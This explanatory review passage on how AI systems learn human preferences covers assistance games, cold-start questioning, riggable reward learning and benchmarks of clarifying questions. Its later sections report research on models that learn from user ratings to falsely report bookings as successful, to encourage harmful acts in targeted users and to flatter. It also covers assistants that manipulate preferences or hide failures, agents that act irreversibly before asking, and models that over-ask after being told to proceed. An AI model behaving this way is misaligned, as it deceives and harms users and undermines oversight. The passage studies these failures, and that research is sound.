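They then had 15 people train a real robot, a Fetch arm on a mobile base, to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People significantly preferred the combined method and thought the robot did the task better when trained that way.

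When trained on five demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't even reach for the goal. It had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer in one of the test layouts than in training. The learned reward function explained behaviour in one environment but failed in another, a problem the comparisons seem to have reduced. The results show that comparisons improved on demonstrations for real people, but not that the demonstration was necessary, because nobody in the study trained the robot with comparisons alone.

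Many participants struggled to steer the robot, yet they did not rate the combined method as significantly easier, possibly in part because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or around 11 minutes for all 15. In later tests with other people, questions chosen by information gain were significantly easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal. However, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites work by Habibian and colleagues suggesting that easy questions can make people think the robot has learned less than it has.

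### Learning while helping

With DemPref, the robot finishes learning before it starts the job. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* argues that this is a bad time to collect information, because people don't yet know what the system will need. When people explain a task to each other, they usually keep communicating during the task.

An *assistance game* has no separate learning phase. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea, the latter under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it, the two players try to maximise

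$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are what the person and the assistant do, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on $\theta$, while the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ can depend only on what has happened so far. If the assistant is able to ask questions, a question is just another action. The assistant should ask when that leads to more reward in total than getting on with the task or waiting.

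In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argue that such an assistant can postpone questions until they matter. In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, without knowing which filling they want. If the robot had to learn the reward function before acting, it could only wait. A robot that learns and acts in one process can make the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when the person is free. If cherries are the only filling in the kitchen, it doesn't need to ask.

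REVOIR makes a similar choice, as does the driving robot that asks only when its possible goals require different actions, but both look only one step ahead. An assistant that solved the whole game would plan the dough, the wait and the question together.

A system can take some useful steps without guessing the person's goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues describe a robot that can open doors for someone. If it tries to infer which door the person wants, it may settle on the wrong one. They propose that it instead increase the person's *empowerment*, which is roughly how many different outcomes the person can bring about. In their example, the robot would open doors B and C, because door A is too small for the person and door D leads to the same place as C. A travel assistant could similarly hold seats on two flights while the traveller is in a meeting, if the airline allows it.

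### Building houses together

Assistance games are hard to solve, and earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In it, a person and an assistant build a house from blocks in a version of the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point, and a mistake loses one.

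A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, produced an assistant that built none of the house. Early in training most of its actions were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped a little, but the researchers warn that this might encourage it to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action from what has happened so far. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to simulate the results of each possible action. In the same test, this assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200.

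The assistant trained with a simulated person, so the researchers had to choose a response model. They compared several candidates with recordings of real players:

| Model of the person | Error in predicting real actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, with planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
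| Imitates recorded players, with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first two models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Assistants trained with them performed worst when paired with other models of the person. Pure imitation predicted people's actions best but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Imitation with planning came closest to real people overall and generally produced the best assistants. The usual response model worked badly here, but 18 recordings of five people were enough to build a better one.

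One assistant in the final comparison had learned from simulated players and then from recordings of an expert helper. It built about 3% of the house and saved the simulated person four of 245 actions. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and saved 66 actions.

Sixteen real people then built the same house several times with different helpers. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

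This comparison is somewhat unfair to the imitating assistant, which had only nine recordings of the expert to learn from. AssistanceZero trained on more than 5,000 simulated games, judging by its training settings. The researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that method is hard to apply to this game.

The assistant also couldn't ask questions in words. It learned from what people built and what they corrected. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it could work out which others to remove. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can learn while helping, but it doesn't test whether an assistant postpones questions sensibly. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. They expect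 this to encourage clarifying questions, but they haven't tried it.

### The price of solving the whole game

Even when the assistant has a fixed model of the person, its best action depends on everything it has seen, because the whole history affects what it believes about $\theta$. The number of possible histories grows very quickly. The problem is harder still if the person also adapts to the assistant, for example by acting in ways that teach it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game, but they also note that finding the best pair of policies is intractable in general.

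Assistance games also usually assume that the person knows what they want from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and studies a robot that helps someone who repeatedly chooses between options while still learning which ones they like. This seems closer to the situation of the viewer who hasn't yet discovered thrillers.

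### Starting from other people

When someone first uses an assistant, it has none of their behaviour to learn from. Researchers call this the *cold-start* problem. The assistant can start from what it has learned about other people.

Suppose half of an airline's customers care mainly about price and the other half care mainly about time. Long layovers are acceptable to 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second. Before asking anything, the assistant should believe with probability 0.45 that a new customer accepts long layovers. By asking whether price or time matters most, it can also learn a lot about the customer's view of layovers. The probability rises to 0.8 if the customer says price and falls to 0.1 if they say time.

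Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system called CAPE that combines observation with questions for chatbots. It first learns from other users' complete preferences which ones tend to go together. When a new user arrives, it asks about the preferences that should be most informative, updates its estimate of the user's preferences after each answer, and predicts the ones it hasn't asked about. If someone dislikes a conversational tone, for example, CAPE might ask next about formal definitions.

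The researchers tested CAPE on simulated users who wanted answers to problems in four subjects. Each problem had 15 preferences to ask about, but users typically cared about only two to four. In the table, 0% is the score of an answer written with no knowledge of the user, and 100% is the score of one written with full knowledge.

| Method | Questions | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense |
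|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask informative questions | 5 | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask | 5 | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| CAPE | 5 | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

CAPE averaged 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for reinforcement learning. A system that asked no questions and assumed that everyone had average preferences scored about 75.5% (second row), so CAPE's five questions added only about five percentage points. The questions were useful because CAPE used information about how preferences go together. Without it, even many questions barely improved on assuming average preferences. Choosing the questions carefully mattered less, since five well-chosen questions did as well as six random ones.

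A system can do well on average and still serve some people badly, as in Park and colleagues' model of majority and minority tastes. In the airline example, one in five of the customers who care about price won't accept a long layover. If the assistant treats a probability of 0.8 as certain enough, it will give those customers flights they dislike without ever asking them.

CAPE also needs complete preferences from many earlier users, who have to answer many questions so that new users can answer only a few. The simulated users were easier to deal with than real ones, because their preferences never changed and they answered consistently. In a separate test where the simulated users elaborated on their answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to invent earlier statements by the user. The simulated user accepted them, though a real person would probably object.

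### Interviews and activity records

CAPE chooses its questions from a fixed list, but a language model can also interview people in its own words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) studied this approach, calling it *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). In its experiments, people's replies were often more informative than prompts or labels written without an interview, and people reported that the interviews took less effort. This fits the lottery experiment, in which people's own instructions left a lot out. An interviewer can remind people of things they would otherwise forget to mention, but only if it raises the right topics.

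For someone who has used a computer for years, the assistant could start from records instead. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns observations such as screenshots into written statements about the person, each with a level of confidence. For instance, it might infer from messages to a friend that someone is preparing for a wedding. An assistant could act on the confident statements and ask about the doubtful ones. It might not need to ask why the person is flying to Melbourne, but it could still check whether they want to arrive the day before the wedding. The drawback is that screenshots also capture everything else on the screen.

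A system can also infer preferences from people's surroundings, without seeing anyone act. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021), Shah's thesis starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A household robot that finds books sorted by colour could infer that somebody cares about their order, and put them back the same way after dusting.

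### When the sources agree on a mistake

Combining two sources helps most when they go wrong in different ways. Suppose a booking site prints layovers in small grey type, and a traveller books a flight without noticing that it includes an eleven-hour layover. The assistant then shows them two flights in the same format, and they overlook the layover again. If the learner reads each choice as evidence that the traveller doesn't mind layovers, with a gap in value of 2 each time, the odds rise to

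$$e^2 \times e^2 = e^4 \approx 55 \text{ to one}.$$

Because the two sources agree, the learner becomes more confident in its mistake and less likely to ask again. A question in a different form, such as "Would you accept an eleven-hour layover to save $60?", would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

When demonstrations and answers conflict, the response model may determine which prevails by a rule that nobody chose deliberately. Bıyık and colleagues cite work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Suppose someone gives five demonstrations of bold driving but chooses the more timid clip both times when asked two questions, and the difference in reward is the same in every case. If the designer sets the reliability of demonstrations to 0.02 and that of answers to 1, it takes 50 demonstrations to balance one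 answer, so the car will drive timidly. If the designer sets both to 1, the five demonstrations will outweigh the two answers and the car will drive boldly.

This person probably does want the timid car, but the low number was meant to represent noise in demonstrations, and the demonstrations of someone who always drives boldly aren't noisy. They may want different things as a driver and as a passenger. A learner that pools all the evidence into one reward function can't represent that difference, so it would do better to ask whether the car should drive the way they do.

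## What if the system influences the behaviour and answers it learns from?

A learner words its own questions and often decides which flights to show, so it influences the answers and choices it learns from. This becomes a problem when the same system learns what a person wants and is also scored on providing it, because it can then raise its score by changing what the person says or does.

### Cheap or fast?

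Suppose half of an assistant's customers care mainly about price and half mainly about time. Cheap flights are easy to find, so the assistant earns 10 for booking one for a customer whose recorded preference is price. Good fast flights are scarce, so it earns only 6 for booking one for a customer whose recorded preference is time. A flight of the wrong kind is worth nothing to the customer.

Suppose the assistant asks, "Does price or time matter more to you?" and everyone answers truthfully. The assistant earns 8 on average, and the customers actually get 8.

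Now suppose it asks, "Shall I find you a good deal, or do you want to pay extra to arrive a bit sooner?" Everyone who cares about price still chooses the deal, but so do 60% of those who care about time. The assistant records "price" for 80% of customers, and the averages become

$$\text{score} = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2, \qquad \text{real value} = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 6.2.$$

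The assistant needs no intention to mislead anyone. Training that reinforces whatever scores well will favour the loaded question.

A learner that accounted for how the wording affects people, and was scored on their real preferences, would ask the neutral question instead. After the answer "a good deal", it would assign a probability of 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63 to the customer caring about price. Its expected score would be only 6.2 with the loaded question, compared with 8 with the neutral one.

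### When can a learner rig what it learns?

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that separate these learners. It treats a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions based on the learner's history $h$, which is everything the learner has done and observed.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function $R$ depends only on facts about the world, which the learner discovers but can't change:

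$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Here $\mu$ is one way the world might be, including what the person wants. The learner's actions affect how much it finds out about $\mu$, but not which $\mu$ is true.

The process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions can't change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over everything it might observe. The assistant that takes answers at face value fails this test, because asking the loaded question raises the expected probability of "price" from 0.5 to 0.8. The average stays at 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 for the learner that allows for the wording.

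Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1.

| What the parents would say | Kind of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
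| Either thing, each parent independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The choice can decide the career, but the child can't steer it towards banking |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Riggable | The child picks banking by asking the mother |

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can arrange to have its goal reversed. The chance that its goal is "white wins" stays at 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by reversing its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

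Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process has the same expected rewards, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the equivalent process can involve strange reward functions. When the parents answer independently and both would say "banker", the child's reward function becomes 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's. That isn't what the parents meant, so the equivalence doesn't make an influenceable process safe.

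Riggable learning can make a system accept a loss that no possible goal justifies. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 for either career. The child still asks her, because that yields a reward of 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would have been better by 1 whichever career was right.

The learner may also avoid asking. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked, it counted half of each career's reward, so it went straight for the banker's money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own estimate, but its true reward was −0.1. In the usual calculation of the value of information, a free answer never has negative value. Here it did for the agent, because hearing the answer would have replaced an easy goal with a hard one.

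### Training on thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to influence users to get better feedback. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with existing safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

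The researchers then made only 2% of users reward such encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It recognised the users to encourage from background details, such as being described as gullible, although the result didn't depend on those particular details. The model scored about the same as before training on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

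Williams and colleagues used other language models to play the users and designed the feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward bad advice. It does suggest that even a small number could be enough to cause the problem. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found with real evaluators that training on feedback can lead models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

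A milder case occurred in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the underlying model, GPT-4o, and users complained that it had started flattering them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced a rollback a few days later. In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal.

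The ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem when combined.

OpenAI's checks had a similar weakness to its training, since a model that has learned to please users is likely to pass a test of whether it pleases them. Before a launch, the company gives a new model to a small share of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they use it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers thought the new model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because it had done well with users.

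Researchers still dispute how much sycophancy comes from feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues found it in models before any training on feedback, although this didn't replicate on OpenAI's untuned models. It also reports that on the ELEPHANT benchmark, 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than humans did. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. According to the ELEPHANT study, preference datasets reward this kind of reply, so training on them could strengthen sycophancy even if feedback didn't cause it originally.

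### Rating what the assistant shows

Sometimes people reward the wrong behaviour because they can't see what happened. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried yet, or to question whether they should travel.

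Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. They assume that a person comparing two runs is Boltzmann-rational but judges each run by what they saw of it, $o$. The person's choice then depends on $\bar G(o)$, the total reward they would expect from a run that looked like $o$. A learner built on the assumption that the person saw everything will treat $\bar G$ as the true total reward.

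Suppose an assistant could try to move a traveller to a better flight. The attempt is equally likely to succeed, which is worth 10, or to lose the traveller their seat, which is worth −20. Leaving the booking alone is worth 0. The assistant can hide a failure. A traveller who hears nothing thinks there is a 20% chance that an attempt failed and an 80% chance that the assistant left the booking alone, so they give silence an expected value of −4.

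| What the assistant does | Real value | How it looks to the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the booking alone | 0 | −4 |
| Tries to switch and reports any failure | −5 | −5 |
| Tries to switch and hides any failure | −5 | 3 |

Training on the traveller's ratings therefore favours taking the gamble and hiding the result. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant gets better ratings by making the person overestimate it more. They also describe *overjustification*, where the assistant gives up real value to stop the person underestimating it. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to plan next steps.

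They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their model. A policy that is best according to the ratings but not in fact must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best in fact but not according to the ratings. The proof assumes that what happened completely determines what the person sees.

A learner could try to allow for what the person can't see. In four small tests where ordinary training failed, this approach found the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to identify the right reward function. A successful switch, for instance, looks the same to the traveller whether or not the assistant was ready to hide a failure, so the learner can't tell from their ratings how much they would object to that. The learner also has to know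 what people conclude from silence, which varies from person to person.

### Steering behaviour instead of answers

A system that never asks anything has the same problem. Suppose a traveller takes the train on 40% of trips and flies on the rest. An assistant that earns reward for predicting bookings will be right 60% of the time if it always predicts a flight. If the assistant stops showing trains and the traveller books from what it shows, it will be right every time. At first, only the evidence has changed, and the traveller would still sometimes take the train if the assistant showed it. After a few years, they may have stopped thinking of trains as an option, and their preferences may have changed too.

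*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this second kind of change. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him the theories has the higher total by the third step. A system that maximises the sum of how much Bob likes each recommendation when he sees it will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks have this objective.

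No limit on how far ahead the system plans is safe for every kind of influence. In Bob's case, a system that considered only the next step would leave him alone. But the same limit will lead a system to show people clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Planning further ahead lets the system take such delayed harms into account, but it also makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them time to work.

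Bob is a made-up case with chosen numbers, but there is some evidence that chatbots change real people's views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy.

### Why "do not influence" is hard to define

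An assistant that introduced a nervous flyer to night trains would change what the flyer wants, just as a good language teacher changes what students want. To say that a system influenced someone, we need to say what they would otherwise have wanted. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person develops with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. By that definition, nearly all useful help is influence, so a designer has to decide which influence is acceptable.

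That depends on whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. They compare eight objectives for such cases and find a flaw in each, including these six:

| Whose preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make them easier to please |
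| The person's at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system resists any change of mind |
| Those they would have had without the system | It gives up on helping them develop better ones |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All of them, acting only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as with inaction | Often the system can do nothing |

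Serving people's original preferences can harm them as well as hold them back, even though it sounds cautious. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served only his original preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that systems can't avoid influencing people and that designers should regulate this influence. It cites research on preferences that people form only when asked. This research also undermines the ideal of an uninfluenceable learning process. If a traveller had no view about layovers before the question, there was no existing preference for the learner to discover.

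One of Kanwal and Tran's proposals is an influence budget:

$$\sum_{t} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

Here $\theta_t$ is what the person wants at time $t$, $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy, $d$ is a distance and $B$ is the total change allowed. A second limit caps the change at each step. The baseline could be to do nothing or, for a tutoring system, to do what a human tutor would do. Kanwal and Tran accept that doing nothing may be the wrong baseline for someone with an addiction, because that person might need their preferences to change.

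The formula also misses some influence because it compares averages. If an assistant made a traveller equally likely to end up loving trains or hating them, the average might not change, and the measured influence would then be zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this, because it compares the whole range of ways the person might develop. Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a starting point and leave the distance, the baseline and the budget for others to choose.

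### Remedies and their limits

Designers could easily prevent the loaded question by not letting the assistant write it. They could fix the wording themselves, or use a separate system that asks the question and gets no reward for convenient answers. Kanwal and Tran similarly distinguish what an AI system does from how it presents options and asks for input, and they assign the second to designers and institutions. But the booking assistant could still show the traveller only cheap flights for months before the separate system asked its question.

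It also helps if the system doesn't know who will judge it. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually know nothing about the paid evaluators who rate them, so they can exploit only weaknesses that many people share. A personal assistant lacks this safeguard because it has to know its user.

Neutral wording may not exist. Kanwal and Tran cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, and neither description is obviously neutral. A designer could instead choose between wordings at random, so that the assistant can't pick the one that suits it. If 80% of customers choose price under one wording and 50% under another, the designer also learns that the answers are weak evidence of what customers prefer.

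Another proposal is to ask people later whether they endorse what happened. Kanwal and Tran require this and call it *reflective endorsement*. It would catch a purchase that someone regrets, but it would miss what the system did to Bob the conspiracy theorist, because he would approve of it. In the experiments on agreeable chatbots, people trusted those chatbots more and thought them less biased. Later review is therefore better evidence when the reviewer can also see facts that the system doesn't control. Checking even a few of the booking chatbot's confirmations against the airline's records would have exposed the false ones. Lang and colleagues mention the similar idea of mixing ratings based on a partial view, which are easy to collect, with ratings based on a full view, which are harder to collect.

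Limits on training seem less reliable. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, but the harmful behaviour persisted even when this made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, and it stopped the booking chatbot from claiming false successes. However, the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filtering model was less able to recognise. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky. Leaving that data out would remove one incentive to flatter, but people can also give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth.

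Armstrong and colleagues propose a more fundamental remedy. Suppose a designer tells a system to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The system could write the function itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the person *would have* written had nobody switched the system on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. In their simulations, a version of this rule removed the agent's reason to avoid asking.

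The system still has to work out what the person would have written, which requires someone to define "written" and "person" precisely. The rule also leaves little room for corrections. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A traveller who wants the option of changing their mind therefore needs an assistant that accepts corrections, but that assistant may benefit from influencing which corrections the traveller makes.

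## How often do today's AI assistants ask?

How often an assistant asks depends heavily on its instructions and the task, even for a single model. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given ambiguous requests and told either to answer or to ask a clarifying question, and it asked 75% of the time. *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the same model averaged only 0.29 rounds of questions per ambiguous programming task.

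Vaughan (2026) summarises another programming test, in which a system using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could ask the user questions and did so in 69% of tasks. It solved 77% of the tasks where it didn't ask and 66% of those where it did, so it may have recognised which tasks were already clear. A system using another model, Kimi K2.6, asked in 87% of tasks and asked nearly three times as many questions, but solved only 69% of the tasks it asked about. These figures are less reliable than first-hand ones because Vaughan's blog posts summarise other people's research.

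People rarely tell an assistant whether to ask questions, so tests that give the model an explicit choice between asking and answering probably overstate how often it asks in ordinary use.

### Asking before personalising an answer

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models find out how someone wants a problem explained before they explain it. A medical student might want technical terms, while a worried patient might want plain language and reassurance. The study combined problems from ten existing tests, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and social situations, with simulated users to make 10,000 cases.

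Each of 21 models answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after a chance to question the user for up to five turns, and with all the relevant preferences provided at the start. In the second condition, the models were explicitly told to find out the user's preferences, but they still asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average.

The questions they did ask weren't very useful. On the scale used for CAPE, where 0% represents no knowledge of the user and 100% represents full knowledge, no model scored above 41% on any of the ten tests. The score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test, meaning that the answer given after the questions suited the user less well than a generic answer would have.

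Li and colleagues attribute many of these failures to asking too little, because models that asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.45). But that can't be the full explanation, because when they made models ask a fixed number of questions, the extra questions made answers fit users better on social situations and worse on maths and science. Li and colleagues suggest that models overcorrect, changing parts of an answer that already suited the user.

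Personalising also made the models less accurate. They answered 65.2% of problems correctly when they knew nothing about the user, 61.8% when they received the preferences at the start and 60.1% when they had to ask. About two thirds of the loss therefore came from trying to follow the preferences, and the rest from having to discover them.

These simulated users answered only what the model asked. Real people often say more, so one or two questions might reveal more about their preferences. The model also had no past conversations with these users. An assistant that remembers past conversations could infer some preferences instead of asking, although it could also misread those conversations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

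### Asking someone who has already answered

A model can also ask too much. Luo and colleagues wrote 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Can you plan a 3-day trip for me?", and continued each conversation with six kinds of simulated user. After the first clarifying question, a precise user might name Kyoto, the dates and a budget of $800, while a vague one might say "Somewhere in Japan in early spring". Another kind declines to explain and tells the assistant to go ahead.

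On the first turn, when every request was ambiguous, the ten models asked a question 77% of the time on average. The table shows how often they made the right choice after the user's reply.

| How the user replied | Right next step | Average of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precisely | Answer | 66% | 37% |
| Vaguely | Ask again | 77% | 95% |
| Off the subject | Ask again | 84% | 96% |
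| With a contradiction | Ask again | 79% | 92% |
| With a factual mistake | Ask again | 73% | 94% |
| By declining to say more | Answer | 44% | 36% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models generally ask too little, and the smallest Qwen model did usually answer without asking more, whatever the user had said. But the averages show more clearly that models ask too much. When users refused to answer a question and told the model to go ahead, models asked again 56% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after nearly two thirds of precise replies. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, since someone who has named Kyoto and a budget might still care what kind of hotel they stay in.

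The researchers also report that models get worse as a conversation goes on, but the scoring seems to explain much of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice on 75.1% of first turns and 74.8% of second turns. But the per-turn results list its second-turn score as 56.3%, almost exactly 0.751 × 0.748. The other nine models' scores follow the same pattern. A conversation seems to have counted as correct only if the model had made every choice correctly so far. Such a score falls over time even when the model is just as good on each turn.

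Models that reason at length before they reply did no better. OpenAI's o3 made the right choice after 64% of replies, compared with 72% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason this way. Luo and colleagues improved two small models by having them first guess which kind of user they were talking to and keep a list of what was still unclear. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 71% to 88%. However, the models chose from the same six kinds of user that the test contained, and real people won't fit them as well.

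### When the assistant can act

A wrong guess in a chat usually produces only a bad answer, but an agent with access to a booking system could cancel a flight because of one. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise when they shouldn't go ahead, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differed in only one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other.

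An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always asks scores zero, and one that decides at random can't expect more than 25%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%.

Two of the eight categories come closest to a request that leaves preferences open. One covers instructions that lack a necessary detail, and the other covers instructions that could refer to more than one action.

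| What is wrong with the unclear task | Average score on pairs | Held back on the unclear task, if it had completed the clear one |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary detail is missing | 51% | 63% |
| The instruction could mean different actions | 39% | 48% |

The last column leaves out pairs where the agent couldn't do the task anyway. Even then, for about half of the ambiguous instructions, agents either went ahead or stopped without saying why. The figures don't show exactly how often agents asked, because Liu and colleagues accepted refusals as well as questions.

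The agents in this test refused or asked for clarification in 63% of the unclear tasks that involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of those that involved only finding or checking information. The rates were nearly equal, although an agent should ask more readily before it changes something than before it writes a report.

The order in which an agent acts can also matter. In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the first flight before pointing out the contradiction, by which time a clarifying question could no longer save the original booking.

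These results seem to conflict with GPT-6 Astra's high scores in the test of asking, acting and relaxing constraints. GPT-6 Astra is newer than any model Liu and colleagues tested, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differed. GPT-6 Astra's main task was to decide how to respond, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents had a job to do and had to notice for themselves that something was wrong.

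### Why a guess can beat a question in training

Deng and colleagues and Shaikh and colleagues both observed in 2023 that language models rarely ask clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), who cite both groups in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the cause is how developers collect human feedback. The people who compare a model's replies usually see only the next reply, so they have to judge a question without knowing what it would lead to.

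Suppose that ten people ask an assistant to choose a flight, and seven care mainly about price while three care mainly about time. The assistant can recommend the cheap flight or ask which matters more. The seven already have what they want from the recommendation, so they prefer it to a question that gives them nothing yet. Even if the other three prefer the question, the standard method gives the guess a reward that is

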